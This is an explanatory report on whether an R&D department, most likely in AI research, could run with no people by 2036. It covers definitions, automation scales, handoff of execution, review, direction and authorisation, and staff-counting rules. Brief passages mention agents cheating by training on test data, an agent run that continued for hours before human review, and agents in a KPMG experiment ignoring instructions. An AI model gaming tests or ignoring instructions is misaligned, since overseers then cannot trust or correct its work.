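# Research and development departments without people: could one work within a decade?

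## What a research and development department does, and how its automation is described

An organisation's research and development (R&D) department looks for new knowledge and turns it into new products or methods. Drug companies, carmakers, chip designers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies run such departments. Until now people have staffed all of them. AI systems have started to take over much of the work, especially inside AI companies, and some observers now expect them to take over all of it. The claim at issue is that by the end of 2036 at least one working R&D organisation in the world will run without people.

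A single real case of a department working without people within ten years would make the claim true, while a sceptic has to rule out every kind of department over that period. The department that is easiest to automate therefore matters much more than the average one. This is most likely a department that does AI research, because nearly all of its work happens on computers.

### What counts as research and development

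The standard definition comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and it bases its statistics on R&D spending and staff on this manual. The name, as the OECD's *Glossary, annexes and complementary material* explains, is that of the Italian town where its statistics experts first agreed on a common method in 1962. R&D, in the manual's wording, is "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", together with work to find new applications for knowledge that already exists. An activity has to meet five criteria at once:

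- **Novel.** The work aims at new findings. For a business, this means findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so copying or reverse-engineering a rival's product doesn't qualify.
- **Creative.** The work aims at new concepts or ideas, which excludes routine changes to a product or process.
- **Uncertain.** Nobody can say at the outset exactly what will come out, or what it will cost in time and money.
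- **Systematic.** Someone has planned and budgeted the work, and there are records of what happened.
- **Transferable or reproducible.** Others can use the result and repeat it. A failed hypothesis counts, provided the failure is on record.

Work done without people must meet these criteria to count as automated R&D. Machine learning engineers have long used software known as AutoML, which fully automates certain well-defined steps, such as choosing a model or tuning its settings. An AutoML program can run unattended, but if it only tunes a known method for a known purpose, it is doing routine work. The OECD similarly counts data processing as R&D only when it is part of a project to develop new data processing methods.

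Under the second criterion, the OECD adds that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D", and concludes that every R&D project needs a researcher. Read literally, this means that a department without people could not do R&D, even if it cured a disease. That seems a poor way to settle the question, because the sentence comes from guidance for statisticians, who had to separate inventive projects from routine ones when all researchers were human. It is more useful to keep the requirement for ideas that go beyond routine, and to leave open whether a person or a machine supplies them.

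### One project, from idea to release

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) provides the most widely used breakdown of AI research work. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI, and their descriptions of the work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The sample is small, but later authors have kept the scheme, including Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

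A hypothetical but ordinary project illustrates the six areas. A team wants to make a language model cheaper to run on long documents. Such models use a mechanism called attention, which in its basic form compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the comparisons. The team starts by reading what others have tried and finds several "sparse" variants that skip most of the comparisons. It then hypothesizes that a better rule for choosing which comparisons to skip would avoid most of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy. Owen's interviewees distinguished high-level planning, which here is the choice to work on long documents, from detailed planning, which is the choice of which variant to try first.

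Designing the experiment includes building it. Someone writes the new attention code, makes it run efficiently on the available chips, and fixes the bugs. Running the experiment means spreading a training job over many machines and watching the logs, because such jobs crash or drift in ways that waste a lot of computing time. The results may be mixed; for example, the new model might handle novels well but contracts badly. The team then has to work out whether the rule is at fault, the code has a bug, or the test contracts were odd. It uses the answer to form the next hypothesis and repeats the process. Eventually, it writes up its findings and tries to persuade colleagues to use the method in the company's next main model.

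In 2024, Owen's interviewees expected machines to take over coding and debugging first, and thought choosing directions and interpreting results would be much harder to automate. These forecasts are two years old, which is a long time in this field, but Owen's finding about high-level planning still holds. Planning takes relatively little of a researcher's dedicated time, yet the productivity of the whole project depends on it. A department could therefore eliminate most of its human hours and still depend heavily on the few that remain.

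An experiment log would not show all the work that supports the project. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists raising money, hiring, buying or renting computing hardware, managing that hardware, and managing office space. The attention project needs all of these, as well as a supply of long documents that the company may lawfully use, a safety check on the modified model, and a decision to release it.

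Authors disagree about how much of this to call AI R&D. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, to the extent that these improve AI, while Owen leaves chip design out. The choice matters because a department that has no people under the narrow definition may still depend on many people whose work the wider one includes.

### Four functions that someone or something must perform

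The six areas are kinds of activity. A second set of terms, for the role a person or machine plays in an activity, is useful for asking whether people are still needed.

The machines are AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a computing cluster or laboratory equipment. In the systems Owen had in mind, a large language model does the reasoning, and developers add features such as a working memory and access to tools. For example, a system that is told to "make this code twice as fast" and then edits and tests the code repeatedly until it succeeds is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question about attention code is not.

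Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the work that companies can hand to agents into four functions. In the attention project they look like this:

- **Execution** is the research work itself. An agent writes the new attention code, launches the training jobs and plots the results.
- **Review** is checking the work and conduct of whoever did the execution. A reviewer confirms that the code does what the write-up claims, and also that the agent didn't cheat, for instance by training the model on the test documents.
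- **Direction-setting** is deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. After the bad result on contracts, somebody has to choose between a new experiment on legal text and a different idea altogether.
- **Authorisation** is approving decisions that are costly or hard to reverse. The full-size training run with the new method needs such an approval, and so does the release of the finished model.

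In a small team, one person may do all four in an afternoon, which is partly why they are easy to treat as one. Agents can take over some of them and leave the rest to people. A researcher who has handed execution to agents may write no code but still spend the day reviewing what the agents wrote. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift in this direction, towards verifying that experiments were well designed and properly run.

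Pistillo and colleagues count the handoff as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to perform every function without human involvement. By this standard, a company whose agents could do everything, but whose chief scientist still approves each large training run, has not completed the handoff.

### Levels of automation

The field has only recently settled on a common scale for the many stages between a fully staffed department and an empty one. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its entries for computer scientists are too vague to help much with AI research. The three researchers therefore listed more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company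 and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it.

They called these numbers ratings. As Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built an index on the scale in September 2026. The index abbreviates "automation level" to AL. The right-hand column below uses invented examples to show each level for one task on the list, monitoring a training run.

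| Level | AI's part, after Epoch AI | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the logs and restarts crashed jobs |
| AL1 | Marginal: an occasional convenience | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | An AI tool summarises the night's logs, and the engineer checks the summary and does the rest |
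| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close human direction | An agent traces a fault and drafts two repairs, and the engineer picks one |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy, looks in now and then, and approves restarts |
| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent keeps the run healthy from start to finish, and nobody looks in |

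For the claim about empty departments, the wording of the top level matters a great deal. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement". Anthropic's version is stricter. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as a system that finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without people. For most purposes nobody would care about the gap between "little" and "no", but here it is the whole question, and a department could score 5 on every task in the original rubric and still employ someone. (Anthropic itself put 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August 2026, and none at AL5.)

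The scale also has limits because its ratings are quite subjective, as Epoch AI concedes, and apply to tasks one at a time. A company-wide average can mislead in either direction. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may keep a small part in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. Such a line is a better place to look for the first department without people than the average, since a single case is enough. Even there, a person still supervises and approves the work at AL4, so an AI-led line of research is still some way from running without people.

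The task list also describes how people do research now, and AI systems may not need every task on it. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings, which may be unnecessary if the systems can pass information to each other in other ways. A department without people would have to produce the findings, but it wouldn't have to automate all sixty-odd tasks and might use methods that no human team would.

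### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines might take over the work of improving machines is about as old as computer science. Its best-known statement is an essay, usually dated 1965, by I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one than any person could, and that one could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", after which, in the line Toner and colleagues quote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

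The idea that AI could automate AI research was a philosophical argument for decades, but AI companies are now starting to plan for it. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite a similar expectation from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

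The claim about 2036 is much more modest than Good's argument. It would hold if a department of agents produced a small but steady supply of useful results, no faster than the human department it replaced. Together, the agents would have to perform the four functions in one field, but no single machine would have to beat people at everything. Someone who finds the intelligence explosion far-fetched could still accept the claim.

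### Why software research would probably come first

The attention project and a drug project both need hypotheses, experiments and analysis. The drug project also needs someone or something to handle samples, and eventually it needs patients. The OECD's examples of experimental development include the clinical testing of an antibody on volunteers. The attention project needs only code, data and computing time, all of which an agent can reach through a network connection. Software research also fully counts as R&D, and the OECD's examples of applied research include new programming languages and operating systems.

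Many software results are easy to check, since a repaired program either runs or fails again, so an agent can often detect its mistakes and retry. Chan and colleagues note that a company could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock, for as long as it had the computing power.

AI companies are especially well placed to use AI in their own research. Toner and colleagues observe that their staff know the models well enough to pick suitable tasks, and that developers have AI research most clearly in mind when they build and test a new model. Staff also often have access to the model before the public does. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

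There is some evidence against this in a large survey of AI researchers that Owen discusses. Respondents disagreed widely about dates but agreed more that AI research is among the harder occupations to automate fully. This conflicts with the claim about 2036 less than it seems to, because the respondents were comparing AI research with other occupations, many of which involve no discovery, while the claim compares one kind of research department with another. AI research could be harder to automate than most jobs and still be the easiest kind of research to automate.

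Fully automating software research is difficult because some of the work is physical. Epoch AI's task list includes keeping large computing clusters running and restoring them quickly after a failure. Agents can do much of this through software, but a person or robot has to replace a burned-out power supply.

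## What "zero humans" and "functional" mean

The person who replaces that power supply might work for the AI company, for a data centre that rents it machines, or for an outside repair firm. Whether the research department then has "zero humans" depends on which of three claims people mean by the phrase. The capability claim is that the department's work would go on if all the people left. The staffing claim is that the department employs nobody. The authority claim is that people have no say in what it does.

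### Three claims that can come apart

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Chess shows how capability can exist without the other two. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that chess computers playing alone now beat teams of a human and a computer. At best, the human can help the team to a draw by deferring to the machine on every move. Similarly, a research department's agents might be able to carry out the whole attention project while the company keeps its researchers and requires their signature on each training run, perhaps because nobody wants to risk testing whether the agents would manage alone.

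The staffing claim can also be true by itself, when a company has no employees but a human boss still supplies its goal and money. Paperclip, for example, is free software for running a business with a team of AI agents, and its makers advertise it for "zero-human companies". The user writes down a goal, such as a note-taking app that brings in a million dollars a month, and assigns agents to be chief executive, engineer and marketer. The user then reviews the strategy, sets the budgets and watches the results on a dashboard.

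For authority, the clearest example is a hypothetical one that Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, discuss in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Both think an AI system could in theory run a whole society before robots are good enough to do its physical work. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the system would tell them exactly what to do. They disagree about how many people it would need (Cotra suggests thousands might be enough, while Lee thinks tens of millions), and Lee hopes that nobody would put up with it. The system would depend on these people's work, but they would decide nothing. A biology laboratory could work this way on a small scale, with technicians moving samples on an agent's instructions.

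For the claim about 2036, a zero-human department is one in which no person does the research, reviews it, sets its direction or authorises it, regardless of who pays them. If such a department keeps working, it also proves the capability claim, that a department could work without people, at least for as long as it lasts. But the capability claim could be true without any such department existing, because a department that could do without people may keep them for years. A department can still count as zero-human if it relies on a repair worker to change a power supply, because that isn't research work, even though the department might stop without it.

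### Complete handoff, and being able to hand off

Two well-known descriptions of AI research without people sound alike but make different claims. Pistillo and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, consider handoff complete when agents build the models that replace them and people take no part in direction-setting, execution, review or authorisation. This standard describes what happens in a company, so an inspector with enough access could check it by finding out who does what. It combines the authority claim with a demanding form of the staffing claim, but only for research, so a company could meet it and still employ thousands of people in sales or law.

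In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "no-human-involved AI R&D" to mean an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end of the essay he restates this as a frontier model being able to train a successor by itself. Both versions describe a capability, which an AI system could have while the company still employs all its researchers. Clark treats companies run entirely by AI systems as a separate development that may "eventually" follow. His estimate that no-human-involved research is more likely than not by the end of 2028 is therefore not an estimate of when departments will have no people.

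Building a successor is also different from doing research. A model that trained its replacement with a known recipe would meet Clark's second wording, but the work might fail the OECD's test of novelty. Pistillo and colleagues set a stricter standard than the claim about 2036 requires, because developing a successor to a frontier model involves some of the most expensive decisions in the industry. A department that only looked for attention methods that use less compute could run without humans and without making any such decision.

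OpenAI's target for March 2028 is weaker than either description. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with "less human input or supervision". If OpenAI announces in 2028 that it has met this target, that won't by itself show that any researchers have left.

Definitions of this kind also need to set a minimum period without human control. Otherwise, a department could count as zero-human just because a reviewer took a few hours to step in. Pistillo and colleagues describe the delay between an agent's action and a person's response as a window of "temporary, unintentional Handoff", because the agents can carry on in the meantime. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for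 another two and a half hours.

### Taking the people out

The removal test makes the capability claim exact by estimating how much useful output would remain, and for how long, if every person left the department. Cotra's definition of full automation is the closest published version. She calls the leading AI company's research fully automated if firing all its technical staff would slow technical progress by less than 25%, a threshold she says is arbitrary.

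Let *k* be what the department produces after its people leave, divided by what it would have produced over the same period if they had stayed. Full automation in Cotra's sense means that *k* is above 0.75. She calls the point at which *k* first rises above zero "adequacy". Farming hasn't reached it, despite centuries of mechanisation, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm. At "supremacy", *k* is above 1 and people reduce output, as in chess.

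"Parity" lies between these. Let *m* be the share of output that the people could still produce without the machines. Parity is when *k* first overtakes *m*, so that losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. A department with *k* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.2 has passed parity, but it would still lose 70% of its output if its people left. So showing that AI contributes more than the staff do is only weak evidence that the department could work without them.

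For the claim about 2036, *k* can be well below 1, because a slow department can still work. Cotra thinks that AI research hasn't even reached adequacy. She guesses that today's agents, left to themselves, would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she allows that tens of thousands of agents might advance research a little over several years. She also notes that it will be hard to tell when agents become adequate, because no company would hand over its research to barely adequate ones. This matters for a claim with a deadline, because the first zero-human department will probably open some time after one becomes possible.

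Cotra's definition doesn't say how long the people stay away, and the answer depends heavily on this. People who leave on a Friday evening leave behind a queue of experiments, computing time the company has already paid for, and machines that were working an hour ago. A weekend mostly tests whether agents can use up these supplies without breaking anything, which is much easier than replacing them. Reports of long agent projects can mislead because they add up hours worked in parallel. Agents in an AI safety project at Anthropic worked in parallel for 800 cumulative hours, a total that ten agents would reach in less than four days and one agent in about a month.

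By the end of a month, the queue has probably run out. The agents have to interpret what they found, drop some lines of work and start others, and a bad choice in the first week can waste the next three. They also face problems that nobody prepared for, such as a supplier changing its software. Cotra guesses that the breakdown would come "within weeks", which falls in this period.

Over a year, nearly everything that people left behind needs renewing. Chips fail, contracts expire, and rival laboratories publish results that make the original plan pointless. Small errors can also build up. Clark gives the example of a method for keeping AI systems safe that works 99.9% of the time. If each generation of models builds the next and the errors compound, reliability falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. A department that revised its own tools every day could make hundreds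 of revisions in a year, but its errors would compound like this only if nothing caught them.

People also know things that aren't in the files they leave behind. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. An AI department has less of this problem than a chip factory, since most of its work is recorded in code and logs, but an engineer may still never have written down why a certain setting is dangerous.

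The most extreme version of the removal test takes away everyone on Earth. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone in which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. These systems would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations. The milestone is useful for thinking about human extinction, but it is the wrong standard for a department, because human research departments would also fail it. They all rely on others for electricity.

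### When a department counts as functional

For the claim about 2036, a functional department is one that produces results that outsiders use, chooses its next problem, repairs its own failures, and lasts at least a year. The first criterion excludes a server that has no staff but writes research papers nobody reads. These working criteria match what most people would expect of a human research department, but someone could reasonably choose others, and each criterion affects how likely the claim is to come true.

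Outsiders are people or organisations who don't belong to the department and are free to ignore its results. In the attention project, they could be the team that builds the company's main model, or another laboratory that reads the paper and adopts the method. Without this condition, the department's own scores would be the only measure of its work, and the "horrendous slop code" that Cotra imagines agents producing would count. Basic research may not be applied for decades, so "use" has to include other researchers building on a result.

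The second condition, choosing the next problem, separates a department from a very good tool. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But people had set both the goal and the measure of success. If a department only had to meet goals set by people, the claim would be close to true already. A department also has to decide what to do once the code is fast, and Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals.

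Self-repair covers both broken equipment and flawed research. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. After an engineer pointed it at the problem, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. A department without people would also have to notice the problem and decide that it was worth fixing, and do the same for flawed results it had already published. Without a self-repair condition, a department would count even if it were certain to stop at its first serious fault.

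The one-year minimum rules out departments that can keep running only by using what people left behind. Without a minimum, a department might qualify after one successful weekend. A longer minimum would make the claim much harder to satisfy by the deadline. A department has to be running without people by the end of 2035 to complete one year by the end of 2036, and it would have to start by the end of 2031 to complete five.

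### Five hard cases

Many real arrangements will fall between a normal department and one with no people. The table gives a separate verdict on each claim for five such cases, assuming the agents do everything a case doesn't mention.

| Case | The department doesn't need people | It employs nobody | People have no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents run experiments overnight while nobody watches | True for one night, which proves little | False: the staff return in the morning | False: people set the task and judge the results |
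| One executive spends an hour a month on the department | Unknown until the executive stops | False, if only just | False: the hour may contain every major decision |
| A board writes a one-paragraph charter and then stays away | True if the department keeps working | True | True once the charter exists, unless the board steps back in |
| Staff are on call for a year, but nobody calls them | Probably true for that year | False | False: they can still overrule the agents |
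| Agents hire human contractors to do some of the research | False | True on the payroll, false in substance | True if the contractors only follow instructions |

The executive's monthly hour adds up to 12 hours a year, less than 1% of a full-time job. But, as Owen found, high-level planning takes little time and affects everything else, so the hours are a poor measure of the executive's influence. An executive who cancels two projects and chooses the next one is directing the department. One who skims a summary and agrees to everything has what the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call formal authority without real authority. Pistillo and colleagues draw on this work to argue that people who approve decisions tend to accept what those who prepared the options recommend. Approving everything still counts as authorisation, so neither executive runs a zero-human department, though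 the second could probably leave without affecting its work.

Human departments have charters too. A university institute may exist to study malaria, and its scientists are still considered to choose their own problems. Their freedom depends on how much the charter leaves open, and "Make language models cheaper to run" leaves almost everything open. In Anthropic's safety project, the agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the rules for scoring the answers, which is much closer to ordering one piece of work than to setting a charter.

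A year in which nobody calls the on-call staff is some evidence that the department can manage without them, but it could also be luck. If a serious problem comes up in one month out of ten on average, about 28% of departments would get through 12 months without one (0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times). The agents might also fail to notice a problem and so not call anyone. Even if the on-call staff do no work all year, the company has kept them because it isn't sure it can manage without them.

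A department with no employees still relies on people if it hires contractors to do its research. When an AI agent pays a technician to run an experiment, the agent gives the orders, but a person still does the work. Buying electricity is different, because the power station's staff aren't doing the department's research. Many cases between these two are harder to classify, and the answer depends on which work counts as the department's own.

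### The strictest and loosest sensible readings

On the strictest sensible reading, the department meets all four conditions for being functional, and for at least a year no person, whoever employs them, performs any of the four functions for it. People may found the department and give it a short charter, and it may buy power, computing time and repairs like any other customer. But nobody is on call, and the board doesn't revise the charter or approve anything during the year. The charter is the only one of the five cases that can meet this standard.

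On the loosest sensible reading, the department still has to be functional in all four ways, and agents still have to choose the problems and do all the execution and review. However, one person may spend about an hour a month approving costly decisions, and staff may be on call as long as nobody calls them. Many people would call this a zero-human department, although strictly it isn't one, and a company would probably reach it sooner than the strict version. The overnight run and the contractors fail on both readings, as does a company with an empty payroll whose owner sets the goals and reviews the work.

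## When the people are counted in another department

A company can reduce a department's staff to zero without automating anything. It can move the people who choose projects to a strategy office, those who check results to an evaluation team, and those who run the computers to an infrastructure group, then hire a contractor for the rest. The department then reports no staff, although people still do all the work. In practice, the company would probably automate much of the work too, so a reported zero may combine a real fall in human labour with a change in where workers are counted. Separating the two requires a department boundary, meaning a rule for whose work counts as the department's.

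### A laboratory that reports zero

Suppose a laboratory has 100 full-time staff in 2030 and does all its research work itself. By 2036, agents write its code, run its experiments and draft its reports. The laboratory employs nobody, and the company announces that it has cut research staff by 100%. But 40 people elsewhere still work full-time on the laboratory's research:

- 6 people in the strategy office set its agenda and approve its plans.
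- 10 people in the evaluation team review its results and repair experiments that the agents can't get working.
- 4 people in the infrastructure group run its computers, which mostly means scheduling training jobs and restarting the ones that crash.
- 20 contractors label data and grade the answers of its experimental models.

The original 100 full-time workers used to do all these jobs, so human labour has really fallen by 60%, to 40 full-time workers. That would still be a remarkable achievement, but the six people in the strategy office would alone be enough to disqualify the laboratory as a zero-human department.

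Attributed human hours are a better measure than staff numbers because they include all the hours people spend on the department's functions, whoever employs them. If a full-time worker puts in 1,800 hours a year, the laboratory's total falls from 180,000 hours to 72,000. Counting hours also accounts for people who divide their time. Sixty managers who each spend a tenth of their time on the laboratory contribute as many hours as six who work on it full-time.

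The starting figure needs the same treatment as the final one. Suppose the laboratory had already used 20 outside labellers in 2030, on top of its 100 staff. It would then have gone from 120 workers to 40, a fall of 67%. Someone who counted the contractors only in 2036 would get 60%, which gives automation too little credit. Someone who ignored them in both years would get 80%, which gives it too much. (The same transfers also inflate figures such as output per employee.)

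### The OECD's rules for counting research staff

Companies were moving researchers around and hiring outsiders long before AI agents existed, so statisticians already have rules for where to count them. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* divides the people around a research project into three groups.

**Internal personnel** work for the organisation and contribute directly to its R&D. **External personnel** are self-employed or work for somebody else, but they are "fully integrated" into the organisation's projects, and the organisation manages their work. **Indirect support** includes cleaners, security guards, canteen staff and the central finance department. The OECD doesn't count them as R&D staff, but it includes their wages in R&D spending under "other current costs".

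The OECD classifies people by what they do and disregards their job titles and degrees. A manager who plans the scientific side of other people's research counts as a researcher. An accountant who works only for one research team counts as supporting staff, but a central accounting branch that handles the budgets of several teams doesn't count at all, even if its accountants do the same calculations.

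These rules catch most transfers within a company. The OECD normally collects figures for the whole enterprise, so it makes no difference whether a researcher works in the laboratory or the strategy office. It also warns that companies often report too little R&D because they overlook work done outside their R&D departments. If the company in the example filled in the survey properly, its R&D figures would include the 6 people who set the agenda and the 10 who review and repair.

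Transfers into or out of the company are harder to detect, as are transfers into central services. The table shows how the rules apply to the four groups in the example.

| People | The OECD counts them if | The OECD leaves them out if |
|---|---|---|
| 6 who set the agenda and approve plans | They work for the same company and spend an appreciable part of their time on this | They decide from a parent company, or each spends less than about 20 days a year on it |
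| 10 who review and repair | They work for the same company, or are outsiders whom it selects and manages | An outside firm does the reviews to order, with its own staff |
| 4 who run the computers | They provide computing specifically for the research projects | They belong to a central computer department that serves everyone |
| 20 who label and grade | The laboratory selects them and manages them as part of its projects | A supplier sends whoever is available, or sells finished labels |

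The official count for the same people doing the same work could be anything from 40 to zero, depending on the contracts. The OECD gives the example of a clerk from a staffing agency who does research-related office work on site. If the agency can replace the clerk without asking the research organisation, the clerk isn't part of the organisation's R&D staff, even though the organisation pays for the work.

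The 20-day threshold can also hide a lot of work. The OECD advises leaving out people who spend less than a tenth of their working year on R&D, because including many minor contributors would inflate the headcount. That is sensible for most purposes. But if 75 managers each spent 8% of their time directing the laboratory, they would do the work of six full-time people and none of them would be counted. An executive who spends an hour a month on the department would also be left out.

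These gaps arise mostly because the OECD wants to count each researcher in a country once. A consultant who delivers a finished study therefore belongs in the consultancy's figures, not the client's. This keeps the national total correct, but the client's figures don't show how much it relies on outsiders. Labelling work can be missing from both companies' figures, because if the task isn't R&D in itself, the buyer records only a cost and the supplier has no R&D staff to report. The spending is still recorded, so an auditor who doubts that a department is really empty should probably start with its invoices.

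Official statistics would also be a poor way to find the first R&D department that genuinely has no people. In its manual, the OECD recommends that surveys skip businesses with no one working in them, on the grounds that such businesses can't perform R&D. If a company set up its department of agents as a separate firm, that firm might never receive a questionnaire. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with another passage of the manual, where the OECD accepts that an organisation could do R&D with only external personnel and no research employees of its own.

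### "Zero-person departments" with human colleagues

Researchers in the Netherlands are already studying departments that have no staff but work alongside people. In March 2026 a Dutch learned society awarded €400,000 to ZODIAC (Zero-person Organisational Departments in Interaction, Accountability and Collaboration). The University of Amsterdam (2026) describes the project as a study of the "zero-person department", in which AI runs a whole department without human staff. Its leaders are Corine Boon, a professor of human resource management, and Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management.

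They plan to simulate such a department and follow it and the people around it in real time. The partners are the accounting firm KPMG and a shared service centre of the Dutch interior ministry. Agents will make the day-to-day decisions and deal with other teams. In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam, Boon says earlier studies have shown that a human in the loop is very important to the success of these departments. She expects people to carry out fewer tasks themselves and spend more time supervising AI. Van Engers asks how agents should report on their work so someone can audit it, and how people can intervene in time when something goes wrong.

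A department of this kind employs nobody, but people elsewhere may review its work and keep the right to overrule it. It would then not count as a zero-human department for the claim about 2036. ZODIAC openly includes the people involved, since their skills, workload and wellbeing are a large part of its subject. It also covers organisations in general, so it is more informative about where human work goes than about whether agents can do research.

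In an earlier experiment, human supervisors and researchers did some of that work. KPMG (2025) reports that it and the University of Amsterdam set up a "zero-person company" with five agents in executive roles. The agent acting as chief executive decided to open a web shop for personalised AI art, in consultation with a supervisory board of people who monitored and coached the agents. Some agents soon strayed from their tasks, ignored instructions or stopped working. The researchers then mapped the company's processes in detail and gave each small task to a separate agent, which they say works much better.

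The company had no human staff, but people helped choose its business, monitored it and redesigned it when it failed. In the laboratory example, they would be among the 6 who direct and the 10 who review and repair. Agents have improved since 2025, so a repeat of the experiment might need less human help. But a count of the people in executive roles would have given zero both before and after the redesign, and missed the human work that kept the company going.

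### The experts who train and test AI models

The 20 contractors in the example have many real counterparts. AI companies pay outside experts to write problems, demonstrate good answers and grade the answers that models produce. Mercor, in San Francisco, is one of the firms that find these experts. Palazzolo writes in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* that Mercor's contractors often specialise in subjects such as software engineering, law and medicine, and that OpenAI is one of the developers it serves.

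In autumn 2025 Mercor had over 30,000 contractors and was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, according to *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*, Briefly's summary of statements by the company and its chief executive. By May 2026 it was paying more than $2 million a day. Two Mercor employees, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), write in *When you go from $2 million a month* that more than 30,000 contractors are active each week. They say the company's business is billing leading AI laboratories and other clients for access to these people.

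In November, Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody wrote of more than five million experts in the company's network who are paid to train frontier models (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The number working each week, as reported in May, is less than one percent of that, so the larger number probably describes a pool of people Mercor can call on.

Neither the five million experts nor the 30,000 active contractors shows how much human labour the laboratories buy. Brazeal and Shimozawa mention payments of over $14 million a week, or roughly $470 for each active contractor. Assuming average pay of $50 an hour, a contractor would work about nine hours a week on average, and together they would do the work of about 7,000 full-time staff. At $100 an hour, the total would be 3,500. A company could therefore describe much the same workforce with any of these three measures,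 but only the full-time equivalent is comparable with the staff of a research department.

Spending on this work has grown quickly even as AI systems have taken over more research tasks. Sacra, which analyses private companies' finances, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. That revenue includes the share Mercor passes on to contractors. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, about twice its valuation a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

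This is decent evidence that AI developers still want a lot of human expertise, but it doesn't show that their research departments need more of it each year. Revenue can also rise because experts charge more or because new kinds of customers arrive, and Foody writes that large companies outside the AI industry now use the same services. He also stands to gain if people believe his claim that demand for specialised knowledge will keep growing as models improve.

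Much of the contractors' work isn't research. In the attention project, a lawyer who grades whether the new method has damaged a model's reading of contracts is helping with the experiment, so her hours count as the department's. If the same lawyer writes sample answers for a legal chatbot that is already on sale, she is helping to improve a product. An accurate count of the department's hours would need the contractors' timesheets as well as the invoice total.

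### Workers nobody was supposed to see

Mercor is open about its contractors because it sells their labor, but a company that sells automation has a reason to keep quiet about its workers.

Nate was an American shopping app whose AI would supposedly complete a purchase from an online shop after the customer pressed "buy". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The US Department of Justice alleges that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Combs (2025) reports in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app* that the charges also mention workers in Romania.

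According to the prosecutors, Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret, and called the figures a trade secret. He had bought AI technology from another company, but Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, it never became able to complete purchases consistently. These are accusations, not court findings. However, the news site The Information had reported in 2022 that the company was using human labour in place of AI.

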